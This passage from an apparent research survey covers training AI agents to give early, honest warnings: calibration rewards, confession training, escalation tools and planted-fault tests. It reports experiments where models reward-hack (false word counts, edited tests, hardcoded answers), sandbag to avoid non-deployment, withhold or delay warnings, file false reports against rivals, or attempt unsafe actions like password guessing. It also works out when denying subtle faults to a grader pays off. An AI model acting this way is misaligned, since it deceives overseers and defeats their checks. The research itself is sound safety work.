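Suppose two of six attempts succeed and the average r is 0.75. Two of the failed attempts hit the same fault, and the agent then states a confidence of 0.2 in one and 0.8 in the other. With the first bracket alone, both steps would have an advantage of −0.33. With both brackets, the advantage is −0.12 for the step that stated 0.2 and −0.72 for the step that stated 0.8, so training now favours the low-confidence warning.

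The agent can also learn from a task it fails every time. The first bracket is then zero, but steps with lower confidence still have a higher advantage. Because each step counts only its own Brier reward, adding more steps does not give the agent a reason to fail on purpose.

### Learning from recorded attempts

Hathidara first trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters offline, on recordings of its own earlier attempts. At each recorded step, the model proposed an action and stated its confidence. The reward depended on whether the action matched the recorded one, whether the format was right, and how well the confidence predicted the outcome of the recorded attempt. The recordings came from ALFWorld (household chores described in text), TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (simulated online shopping). The table shows the AUROC of different predictors of success on recordings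 held back from training.

| Predictor | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length alone | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, adjusted for step number and length | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

After training, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence came from successful attempts about 4.3 times as often as the average step did. Before training, the figure was between 1.1 and 1.6.

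Part of the improvement comes from getting the agent to state its confidence at all. In one WebShop test, the untrained agent gave a number only 8% of the time, and the analysis treated each missing number as 0.5. When Hathidara counted only the steps where the untrained agent gave a number, its AUROC was 0.610 in ALFWorld and 0.619 in TextWorld, so its stated confidence was somewhat more informative than the first row of the table suggests.

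In the same WebShop test, adding any of six calibration rewards raised the AUROC from 0.559 to between 0.820 and 0.882. The form of the reward made no clear difference. Even using 1 − |c − Y|, which is not a proper scoring rule, gave an AUROC of 0.839. Under that rule, an agent that thinks failure is more likely than success maximizes its expected reward by reporting 0. But AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can stay high when the probabilities are badly exaggerated.

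The learning algorithm mattered more. With the same reward, a variant of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others reached 0.801 and 0.876 in two runs, while GRPO reached 0.613 and 0.676.

The third row of the table is a reason for caution about all of these figures. Successful attempts tend to differ in length from failed ones, so the step number is itself a clue to the outcome. In ALFWorld and TextWorld, step number and output length predicted success better than the trained agent's confidence did. The confidence still carries some information of its own, as the adjusted figures in the last row show. The same adjustment reduces the untrained agent's AUROC to between 0.479 and 0.534. In ALFWorld, however, the trained agent's adjusted figure depended on when training stopped, and was between 0.61 and 0.64 at four checkpoints but only 0.534 at another.

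The untrained model also had information about its chances of success that its stated confidence did not convey. Its average uncertainty over the next word (token entropy) predicted success with an AUROC of 0.741 in ALFWorld, 0.667 in TextWorld and 0.806 in WebShop. After training, stated confidence became the better predictor in all three environments. The AUROC for token entropy fell below 0.5 in TextWorld and WebShop, meaning the model tended to be more certain of its words in attempts that failed. A principal who had been using token entropy as an independent check would have lost that check.

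### Learning from live attempts

Hathidara then trained the same model online, on its own attempts in ALFWorld, for 120 rounds of four tasks with six attempts per task. Every version with a calibration reward also included a term to influence the spread of confidences. One such term, 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), pulled confidence c towards 0.5. Another, the dispersion term, rewarded distance from the group's average confidence. The balanced versions gave successes and failures equal weight within each group. A control version rewarded only task success and the right format.

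| Training | Tasks solved | Calibration error | AUROC at first step | AUROC over first three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 0.419 | 0.562 | 0.689 |
| Control | 18.8% | 0.429 | 0.568 | 0.708 |
| Brier, pulled towards 0.5 | 19.4% | 0.115 | 0.642 | 0.761 |
| Balanced Brier, pulled towards 0.5 | 19.7% | 0.114 | 0.697 | 0.765 |
| Brier with dispersion | 18.9% | 0.054 | 0.700 | 0.790 |
| Balanced Brier with dispersion | 20.3% | 0.053 | 0.670 | 0.737 |

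The fall in calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 is less impressive than it looks. Only about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and training lowered the agent's average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always stated the overall success rate would be as well calibrated as the one that always said 0.64, and its Brier score would be between 0.044 and 0.054, the same range as the trained agents' scores. Over the first three steps, where successes are more common, a constant forecast would score between 0.15 and 0.16, and the trained agents scored between 0.137 and 0.157.

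Some of the remaining calibration error probably comes from the reward itself, which includes a term that pulls confidence towards 0.5. Under this reward, an agent that believes its chance of success is p earns the most by stating (p + 0.2)/1.4, so it should state 14% when certain to fail and 86% when certain to succeed. If its true chance averages 5%, its stated confidence should average about 18%, and the actual average was 16%.

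AUROC is better evidence that the agents learned something, because a constant forecast would score 0.5. It rose in all four calibrated versions over the first three steps, while the control's small gain could have been chance. Among those steps, the 10% with the highest stated confidence led to success 56% to 66% of the time, up from 49%. The agents solved about as many tasks as before.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

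An agent's confidence can predict success because the agent recognises easy tasks or because it notices that the current attempt is going well. The second ability matters more for early warnings. In the ten-step task, an agent might correctly report 0.64 at the start and give lower figures for harder tasks, but still report 0.64 after seeing the fault. A principal could use its confidence to choose between tasks, but not to decide when to intervene in one.

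Hathidara separates these abilities by changing which steps the AUROC compares. A between-task version gives every step its task's average confidence, so it measures only how well the agent ranks tasks. A within-task version compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. The strictest version also compares them only at the same step number, so the length of an attempt gives no clue to its outcome.

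In ALFWorld, most of the gain came from ranking tasks against one another. Between-task AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, but only one version's gain was statistically clear. Hathidara had chosen within-task AUROC as the test in advance, and no version passed it. Within-task AUROC fell by 0.026 to 0.092 on tasks where both the trained and untrained agents had mixed results. None of these changes was statistically clear, because each comparison used only 7 to 13 tasks. The strictest comparison, over all steps, showed no clear change either.

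In a more encouraging comparison, the version with Brier and dispersion beat the control by 0.127 on the within-task measure, and the confidence interval excluded zero. But this result came from five tasks, and the control had done worse than the untrained agent.

Training mainly made the agent recognise hard tasks sooner. In a test on 64 tasks, the untrained agent, set to always give its most likely output, reported exactly 50% confidence at the first step every time. It began to rank tasks by difficulty only after feedback from the environment. The trained agents did so to some extent at the first step, before any feedback. They probably learned this from tasks where every attempt had the same result, because when every attempt at a task fails, training lowers the agent's confidence at every step, including the first.

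A principal can use such a forecast to decide which tasks need help from the start. But after a few steps, the untrained agent could rank whole tasks about as well as the trained one. If the principal had kept only the half of tasks with the highest early confidence, 36% of attempts would have succeeded with the untrained agent and 35% to 36% with the trained one.

In TextWorld, by contrast, within-task AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps. Both gains were statistically clear, but there was none over the whole attempt. A control trained without the calibration reward did about as well over the first three steps, at 0.517 compared with 0.506 with the reward, so Hathidara does not credit the improvement to the scoring rule.

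A live test in WebShop was inconclusive because the agent almost never succeeded. In ALFWorld, the AUROC of a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 0.697 to 0.729, which could have been chance.

These agents are also weak by current standards. The success rate of Hathidara's live agent stayed near 20%. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) report in *From Outcomes to Steps* that GRPO training brought a model with only 1.5 billion parameters to 73% in ALFWorld, although the set-ups differ. A more capable agent might be better at noticing when an attempt has gone wrong, but it would also have fewer failures to learn from.

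### Other ways to train early forecasts

Early confidence is hard to train partly because it may vary too little. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of training learns only from the confidence values a model happens to produce. If a model nearly always outputs 50%, the training has little to learn from.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with *CALIBER*, a method that asks a model for its confidence before and after it reasons about a question. They score the early figure against the model's success rate across all attempts at the question, and the later one against whether the answer is correct. When they trained everything together, the early figures collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered, because the reward for early confidence varied so little between attempts that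 the other rewards outweighed it. They solved the problem by first training the early confidence alone, for 400 steps in a small model and 100 in a larger one.

Finlay and colleagues also tested a model that stated its confidence only before reasoning. Its calibration error on maths problems was 0.023, among the lowest in the study, but its AUROC was 0.508, close to chance, because it had in effect learned to state its average success rate.

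*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewards a model for being more confident at more promising points in its reasoning than at less promising points in the same attempt. This targets the ability that Hathidara's ALFWorld agents failed to gain. But a probe estimates this confidence, so the method does not directly train the model to report its doubts.

Another approach is to ask for forecasts that the principal can check sooner. In *ANTE* (2026), Ge, Ruan and colleagues trained coding agents to predict the result of each action before taking it, such as whether a test would pass, and to say whether they trusted the prediction. The agent gains α if a trusted prediction is right and loses αq*/(1 − q*) if it is wrong, where q* is a target accuracy. With a target of 80%, the agent loses four times as much for a wrong prediction as it gains for a right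 one, so trusting a prediction has a positive expected reward only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. The agent also receives a small fixed penalty for declining to trust a prediction, which discourages it from doing so too often.

During training, the share of correct predictions rose from 44% to 69%. The largest agent fixed 57.2% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, 6.2 percentage points more than a matched agent trained without predictions.

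The principal can score such forecasts even if she later stops the task, unlike forecasts of eventual success. But an agent could correctly predict that every test it runs will pass without ever mentioning that it expects to miss the deadline.

### Calculating confidence from outside the agent

A principal can also estimate the chance of success without asking the agent. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, do this after an agent has finished. They use the probabilities the model gave to its own words during the attempt to compute 48 measurements, such as how certain it was at the first and last steps and how much its certainty changed in between. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) converts these measurements into a probability of success. It needs only a few hundred labelled attempts.

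The table compares this estimate with the confidence the same agents stated. The agents had no special training in calibration. SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, GPQA tests graduate-level science, and Humanity's Last Exam covers many expert subjects.

| Questions | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, calculated | AUROC, stated | AUROC, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
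| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the method nearly eliminated calibration error but barely changed AUROC. It mostly corrected the overall level of confidence and only slightly improved how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The level of confidence may also be wrong on new kinds of task. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the method to one set of exam questions, MMLU-Pro, and applied it to another, Humanity's Last Exam, the AUROC was still 0.645, but the calibration error was 0.504. Fitting it to seven sets of questions worked better. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general AI assistants, this version had a lower calibration error than one fitted to GAIA itself (0.118 compared with 0.142), but also a lower AUROC (0.647 compared with 0.686).

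This approach does not depend on the agent being willing to report a problem. But an estimate based on the whole attempt comes too late for the principal to intervene, and many of the most informative measurements came from the last step. Zhang and colleagues suggest applying the same measurements to unfinished attempts.

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, use a separate predictor that watches a robot and forecasts, at each step of an attempt, whether it will succeed. They prove that the forecast with the best expected Brier score at each step is the robot's true chance of success from that point. They train each forecast to match the next one, and only the last to match the outcome. This works because an honest forecast equals the expected value of the next honest forecast. In tests on several robot-control models, this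 method gave better Brier scores than training every forecast on the outcome.

Liu and colleagues studied critics, which are separate models that estimate future reward during training. Critics became worse at telling good actions from bad ones the further they were from the end of the task, and were close to guessing at the greatest distances. Critics are not rewarded for hiding bad news, so this suggests that the weak early confidence Li and colleagues found in untrained agents need not mean the agents were withholding bad news.

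### When a low report stops the agent

In Hathidara's experiments, nothing happened to an agent that reported low confidence and its attempt always continued, so it had no reason to hide its doubts. The experiments show how well an agent can learn to forecast, but not whether it would stay honest if its forecasts had consequences.

If the principal stopped any attempt with a stated confidence below 0.3 and counted it as a failure, the agent would again gain by reporting a figure at or just above the cutoff. In the ten-step task, an agent that has seen the fault would earn 0.94 under this reward by honestly reporting 0.25, 1 by reporting zero, and 1.06 on average by reporting 0.3.

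Systems that stop failing agents can avoid this incentive by using a separate monitor. *StopLoss* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the agent's last three actions and their results. The agent itself does not change, so it cannot learn to avoid the monitor's alarm. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) sets the alarm threshold according to the share of attempts that would have succeeded that the principal is willing to stop by mistake.

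A developer who wants the agent's own forecasts could let every training attempt run to the end and stop attempts early only when the agent is in use. This is practical in a simulation, and the agent would never lose reward for giving a warning. The agent would lose this protection if the developer later trained it on records of real use and counted the stopped tasks as failures.

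## Rewarding AI agents for admitting problems

A principal who sees a stated confidence of 0.25 learns that a task is in trouble but not why. She needs a description of the fault to repair it, but a description is harder to score than a probability because no single outcome settles whether it was right. Some developers reward a model for admitting problems after it has finished, while others give it a way to report them as it works.

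### Confession training

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to produce a second output, called a confession, after its answer.

1. The model answers the user, and training rewards the answer as usual for correctness, style, safety and so on.
2. A system message asks the model for a confession.
3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and lists any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
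4. A separate reward model scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the assessment is accurate and the uncertainties are all there.

The confession's score never changes the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in.

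In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its actual length, which could fool a grader that didn't count the words. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not met the word counts.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke scheming, broken instructions, invented facts and reward hacking (earning reward through an unintended shortcut). Averaged across the tests, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases, apparently counting all responses and not only those with violations. On that reading, it confessed to about 91% of its violations if it broke its instructions in half of its responses, and to 78% if it did so in a fifth.

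OpenAI found that when the model failed to confess, it was almost always because it was confused by ambiguous instructions or hadn't noticed its mistake. GPT-5 Thinking also confessed fairly well without this training, and the researchers found no deliberate omissions in that case either. The training may therefore have made confessions more thorough without making the model more honest.

Barak and colleagues later compared the model's confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit breaking a particular instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. Training changed its confessions little when it had behaved well.

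Full admissions became more common in most of the tests but less common in a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). In that test, the model read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Most of its apparent failures to confess were borderline cases in which it admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the limit. Confessions may therefore be more reliable about what a model did than about why it did it.

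### A grader that the model could fool

A model that learns to fool the grader of its answers might also learn to fool the grader of its confessions. To test this, OpenAI used the same weak grader model for both. The tasks again required sentences of set lengths, and the grader was bad at counting. The model being trained learned to exploit this, so its answers received better grades while their true accuracy fell.

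The model's confessions improved over the same period, although the grader that scored them was just as easy to fool. By the end of training, the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

This result is encouraging, but it involves only one kind of cheating, which is simple and easy to describe. The researchers also did not repeat the experiment without confession training. They expect the model would not have become more candid without it, but some critics think it might have.

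### Is honesty the easiest path?

Barak and colleagues argue that a model usually gets more reward for confessing honestly because telling the truth is easier than inventing a convincing lie. In their example, an honest attempt at a difficult programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The model does best to hack, but it can then easily show how it did so, and the grader has to check only that one claim. Even if a false denial would fool the grader half the time, admitting the hack gets more reward as long as the grader accepts the admission more than half the time.

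Suppose the grader accepts a true admission with probability v and a false denial with probability f. If either earns 1 when accepted and 0 when rejected, honesty has the higher expected reward when v is greater than f. This is probably the case for blatant cheating, because the model can point to the evidence.

Critics reply that the condition fails for problems a human reviewer would also miss, such as subtle tampering with a measurement. If the model reports no problem, the grader can find one only by checking the work. The model might also admit a trivial fault and leave out the serious one.

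Suppose the grader notices a subtle problem 1% of the time but misunderstands a complicated admission 5% of the time. Then the model gets the reward 99% of the time if it denies the problem (f = 0.99) but only 95% of the time if it admits it (v = 0.95), so it does better by denying it. The developer could add a bonus for the most serious problem that the model accurately admits. A bonus of 5% of the ordinary reward would be enough, since 0.95 × 1.05 is just above 0.99. If the grader accepted such admissions only 20% of the time, the bonus would have to be about four times the ordinary reward.

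Supporters of the method answer that a model can rarely be sure which denials will succeed, especially if the grader has more computing time than the model. Developers could also plant opportunities to cheat and reward the model for reporting them. The disagreement depends mainly on whether honesty learned on detectable problems carries over to undetectable ones. A model capable enough to predict which problems its grader will miss has less reason to admit them.

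Barak and colleagues also note that a model might answer every question in a confession honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody knew to ask about. They therefore see confessions as a supplement to monitoring the model's written reasoning, not a replacement.

### Why confessions do not come sooner

In the ten-step task, an agent could see the fault at step 3, say nothing, fail at step 10 and then confess. It would earn the full reward for honesty, the same as if it had first noticed the fault at step 9. The confession might stop the principal from relying on bad work, but it would come too late for her to intervene. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions are made after the fact.

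A possible alternative to special training is to add a field for unresolved problems to every report. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, tested this on GPT-5.6 Sol with 100 records of earlier work. In each record, a tool had accepted a query but never returned the results needed to answer the user's last question.

When the form included such a field, the model reported the missing results in 29 cases, compared with 5 for a simpler form that listed only findings. But in 71 cases it declared that nothing remained unresolved. The model could identify the gap, since it answered yes in all 110 records Rocchia checked when he asked directly whether any data was missing.

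The form added nothing for a reader who also had the model's ordinary answer. In a second run, all 30 forms that stated the gap came with answers that also mentioned it. The model wrote the form and the answer together, whereas a confession is a separate response to a separate request. This difference may matter as much as the training.

### A way to report during the task

Agents that cheat usually notice a problem with the task. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which coding agents cheated when the tests conflicted with the specification. In its reasoning, the agent recognised the conflict in 97% of these episodes. In 35%, it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice what it did.

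Agents that cheat also disclose less. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers 44 model versions, estimates that agents mentioned the conflict in about 83% of final reports when they had not cheated and 51% when they had. Among agents that had not cheated, newer versions disclosed more often. A keyword search found disclosure in 54.6% of their reports for versions released before July 2026 and 87.2% for later ones.

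An agent that immediately reports a defective test gives the principal a chance to repair it, and may have less reason to cheat. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested this with eight models from five developers. The agents worked on nine programming problems whose automatic checkers rejected some valid solutions or used faulty data. Each model attempted each problem five times under each condition, for 360 episodes per condition.

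Some agents had a tool for reporting concerns to an independent authority, and some had a written policy that prohibited editing the tests or hardcoding answers (returning memorised outputs without solving the problem). Gomez counted either prohibited action as reward hacking, even if the agent's solution was correct.

| What the agent received | Episodes with reward hacking | Episodes in which it used the tool |
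|---|---|---|
| Neither tool nor policy | 23.6% | – |
| A brief instruction not to cheat | 16.9% | – |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | – |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% | 26.4% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped hacking, including Claude Fable 5 and all three OpenAI models. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, accounted for all the remaining cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked more often than before when it had only the tool or only the policy.

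The agents did not use the tool as an excuse to give up. They solved 52.5% of problems with both measures and 50.6% with neither. They hacked in only 2 of the 154 episodes in which they filed a report.

Of the 154 reports, 153 named the actual defect. Gomez compared the reports with a monitor that read the agents' visible reasoning and code comments. Across the conditions with the tool, the monitor alone identified the defect in 38.2% of episodes, and the monitor and reports together identified it in 48.3%.

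These figures also imply that when the monitor found the right defect, the agent filed no report about 70% of the time. Agents often had the information but did not use the tool to report it. In other episodes they may not have known about the defect, because some defects were visible only in the hidden tests.

The tool's instructions also included the advice that escalation "is always preferable to gaming the tests", so the experiment can't separate the effect of having the tool from that of being told to use it. Gomez included only models that hacked in at least 8% of episodes at the start, and did not train any of them. The results therefore show how existing models respond to a new option, but not what they would learn if reports affected their reward.

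### When to hand over a task

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives a rule for when an agent should hand its task to a stronger but more expensive model.

Suppose the agent believes it will succeed with probability b, and the stronger model would succeed with probability q. Help costs h, a wrong answer costs L, and each further step by the agent costs s. With n steps left, the expected costs from now on are

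h + (1 − q)L if the agent hands over the task, and

ns + (1 − b)L if it finishes alone.

Handing over is cheaper when the first amount is smaller than the second. Rearranging gives the threshold:

b < q − h/L + ns/L.

The agent should ask for help more readily when the stronger model is reliable, when errors do a lot of harm compared with the resources help uses, and when much of the work remains.

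In Shaikh's example, q is 0.9, h is 0.15, L is 1, s is 0.002 and the task has 40 steps. The threshold is 0.9 − 0.15 + 39 × 0.002 = 0.828 after the first step and falls to 0.75 by the end. An agent that believes its chance is 0.8 should therefore hand over the task if more than 25 steps remain, and otherwise finish it.

This rule ignores what the agent might learn by continuing. In Shaikh's simulation, the agent succeeds 60% of the time on its own, so its starting belief is already below the first threshold. Under this rule, it handed over 68% of tasks, mostly after one step, and 93.4% of final answers were correct. A rule that accounted for future evidence handed over 40% of tasks, got 96.0% of final answers right and cost less.

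The better rule sets a threshold of only 0.02 to 0.08 until the last step, when it jumps to 0.75. An agent with a 0.25 chance of success should therefore continue almost to the end, because another step costs little and may resolve its doubts. That is efficient only if late help is as good as early help. When Shaikh multiplied the cost of each step by ten, the threshold was about 1 for the first 20 steps, so the agent should hand over immediately. A principal who needs early warnings should include the damage from delay in the cost of a step. She could also ask the agent to report its doubts before it hands over.

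No threshold helps if the agent is confident and wrong. Shaikh altered the simulation so that up to 30% of failing attempts looked like successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent asked for help less often.

Shaikh also tested a fixed threshold on 257 programming tasks, using two Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model solved 62.3% alone. When it handed 37% of tasks to the larger model, on average 29% of the way through, the pair solved 74.7% and generated slightly fewer tokens than the smaller model did alone. Waiting for the smaller model to finish each answer before deciding whether to hand over the task took about 40% more tokens for the same accuracy. However, each token from the larger model takes more computation to produce. The estimate of success also came from a separate calculation on the smaller model's word probabilities, so the test did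 not depend on whether the model would admit doubt.

### Pricing warnings and false alarms

Shaikh's rule minimises the principal's costs, but an agent responds to its own reward. As with warning pay, an agent that receives 1 for success, 0 for failure and *a* for escalating will escalate when its chance of success is below *a*. To match Shaikh's simple rule, the principal would set *a* at 0.828 after the first step and slightly lower after each later step. This decline gives an agent a small reason not to wait if it expects to learn nothing more.

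If escalation counts as failure, a is zero and the agent should keep trying as long as it has any chance of success. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes of a serious security incident, in which agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. If escalation counts as full success, the agent gains by escalating every task. Even a well-chosen intermediate reward leaves the problem that Levitt and Snyder identified, because an agent that is well rewarded for escalating has less reason to prevent faults.

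When help follows a warning, the principal can instead reward the final result and deduct a set amount for the help. In the ten-step task, help raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.6 for an agent that has seen the fault. If success earns 1 and the deduction is 0.15, that agent gains 0.20 on average by asking. An agent that has not seen the fault already has a 0.9 chance of success and would lose by asking, because help could raise that chance by at most 0.1.

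A principal who can investigate each warning can also price false alarms directly. Suppose she pays G for a warning that proves correct and deducts F for one that does not. If the warning has no other effect on the agent's reward, an agent that thinks a fault has probability p gains by reporting it when

pG > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(G + F).

If F and G are equal, the agent stays silent until it thinks a fault is more likely than not, which is usually too late. If an unreported fault does the principal nine times as much harm as a needless investigation, she should want to hear about any fault that is at least 10% likely, so F should be one ninth of G. Nine out of ten warnings at that threshold will be false, and if the principal treats false warnings as misconduct, the agent will stop giving them.

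Gomez's experiment gives little guidance on how often agents would raise false alarms, because every problem in the conditions with the tool had a defect. Rocchia included a matching set of 100 records in which the data missing from the others had arrived. The model's forms never falsely stated that the data was missing, but he did not reward the model for warnings. Competition may also lead agents to file false reports. Gomez cites work by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents did this to eliminate their rivals.

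### Keeping warnings from costing reward

In confession training, a developer can promise that an admission will not reduce the task reward, because the agent makes it after the task is over. If the developer asks for the same kind of report during the task, for example at step 3, and the principal then stops the task, the report does affect the task reward.

The developer could separate the two rewards by training the words of the report only on honesty and everything else only on the task. Losing task reward would then not directly discourage the warning, but it would still discourage what the agent did beforehand, including the check that uncovered the fault. In the ten-step task, an agent that checks and warns averages 0.54 in task reward, while one that never checks averages 0.64. Training could therefore produce an agent that reports every fault it sees but has learned not to check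 for them, much like Kuvalekar and Ravi's agent that delayed searching for flaws.

To prevent this, the warning must leave the task reward unchanged. If the developer cannot let every attempt finish, she could give a stopped attempt the average reward of similar attempts that hit the same fault and continued, which is 0.25 in the ten-step task. The honesty reward then makes reporting the fault the better choice. Her estimate does not have to be exact. If she gave 0.4 by mistake, an agent without the fault would still prefer its 0.9 chance of success to a false warning.

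Separate rewards may still interact, because confession training changes the same weights the model uses for its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the main model works. Training the reporter then cannot change how the main model does the task, but a principal who acts on the reports can still change the main model's reward.

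## Testing whether an agent spoke when it knew

A principal who rewards warnings or penalises silence has to work out whether a silent agent had anything to report. She can plant a fault and record when evidence of it appears, or look for statistical patterns in the agent's reports. With an AI model, she can also look for the information in its internal activations. Planted faults give the most direct evidence of delay, but none of these methods proves by itself that an agent chose to withhold something.

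### Planting a fault and timing the response

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, started with 102 software repair tasks that an agent could normally complete and altered the environment in up to twelve ways per task. Six of the alterations are persistent barriers, such as read-only source code, that only someone outside the task can remove. Others either block testing but still let the agent write a repair, or disappear when the agent tries again.

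For each persistent barrier, the researchers specified in advance what an agent would have to observe before it could conclude that it needed outside help. If the source code is read-only, for example, the agent must see an edit fail and must also either see that another user owns the file or try and fail to change the file's permissions. The point of sufficient evidence, t*, is the step at which the agent has made all the necessary observations. A program finds t* by comparing the agent's commands and their results with these criteria.

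An agent makes a premature handoff if it gives up before t* or abandons a temporary fault without retrying. It over-persists if it keeps issuing fruitless commands after t*.

Reporting delay is the time between an agent having enough evidence of a fact and reporting it. An agent that first reports a barrier at step s has a delay of s − t*. In the ten-step task, an agent that sees the fault at step 3 and reports it at step 8 has a delay of five steps. An agent that never reports has no measured delay, so averaging only the measured delays would make the group look faster than it is. Measuring the share of runs with a report within a given number of steps avoids this problem.

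Chen and colleagues gave eight models 80 steps per task. They ran each task with the ordinary tools, then again with an extra tool for handing the problem to a human. In the second run, they instructed the agent to use that tool for barriers it couldn't remove. The table shows the results for persistent barriers.

| | Ordinary tools | With the escalation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached t* | 98.6% | 99.1% |
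| Average step at which they reached it | 7.51 | 7.52 |
| Average tool calls after t* | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that stopped within ten steps of t* | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that reached the limit on steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after t* | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The escalation tool barely changed how soon agents gathered the evidence, so the improvement came from what they did afterwards. Even without it, agents could stop honestly, because the ordinary submission tool let them declare the result unverified. Under persistent barriers, every unsafe request the researchers detected, such as guessing a password or disabling a test, came after t*, so reporting promptly would have let a principal step in first.

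The tool also caused some premature handoffs. In ten runs with a temporary fault, agents handed over the task without writing any repair, although the system would have recovered after two failed calls. Nine of these runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on tasks with temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. A principal who measured only delay would have missed the premature handoffs, so planted faults should include some that the agent can overcome.

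Prompt reports can also be incomplete. A second model rated 3,149 of the agents' requests for help under persistent barriers. Nearly all fully described the barrier and the help the agent needed, but 35.7% left out part of the agent's progress, such as what it had already repaired or tested.

| Model | Reduction in calls after t* with the tool | Runs with a request for help | Requests with enough information to act on |
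|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.9 | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.4 | 93.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.8 | 90.8% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.4 | 82.0% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 45.0 | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.4 | 68.9% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 4.2 | 49.4% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.9 | 19.7% | 86.9% |

### What a reporting delay proves

A long delay after t* proves that the agent had the evidence in its record and didn't act on it, but not that it drew the right conclusion from that evidence. Chen and colleagues investigated this with Qwen3-Coder 30B, the model that used the tool least. On 102 new tasks, they added a monitor that tracked the errors the agent had seen. Once these matched a known pattern, the monitor reminded the agent to review what work was still possible and gave it a partly completed request for help.

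The share of runs with a handover rose from 16.3% to 42.5%, although the monitor used only results that the agent had already received. This suggests that the agent often failed to connect its observations rather than withheld a conclusion. But the reminder came close to asking for a report, so the experiment can't show whether the agent had failed to recognise a barrier or just hadn't been asked about it. The researchers removed the barrier after each handover and let the agent continue, and completed repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

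To test for a strategic motive, a principal could plant the same fault in two versions of a task. In the first, a warning would end the task and forfeit the reward, and in the second, the agent would lose nothing by giving one. If the agent took longer to report the fault in the first version, that would be evidence that it was responding to the incentive. Smith and colleagues recommend the same kind of test for distinguishing a plan from a reflex. Chen and colleagues did not vary what an agent would lose by reporting.

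Their barriers were also easy to report, because the agent had not caused them. An agent might take longer to report its own mistake. The barriers also stopped the work, so agents could hardly avoid the evidence. With a less obvious fault, an agent that never checks never reaches t*, so it has no delay to measure. Kuvalekar and Ravi's agent, which puts off looking for bad news, would then seem prompt. A principal should therefore also measure how long the agent takes to find evidence available to it.

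The measured delays also depend on the choice of criteria, and every delay would be longer if the principal counted from the first failed edit instead of the failed attempt to change permissions. An agent that could recognise planted faults might report those promptly and stay silent about real ones.

### Looking for predictable changes in confidence

In ordinary tasks, the principal usually doesn't know t*. If the agent has stated its chance of success at every step, she can still test whether those figures are consistent with honest beliefs.

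Let H_t be everything the agent has seen by step t, and b_t the chance of success it reports. An honest Bayesian agent reports b_t = E[Y | H_t], the expected value of the outcome given what it has seen. Its next report will then have the expected value

E[b_{t+1} | H_t] = E[ E[Y | H_{t+1}] | H_t ] = E[Y | H_t] = b_t.

The second equality holds because H_{t+1} includes everything in H_t, so the agent's expected next belief, given what it knows now, equals its current belief. This is the martingale property. In the ten-step task, the agent's confidence will certainly change at step 3, but the expected change is zero.

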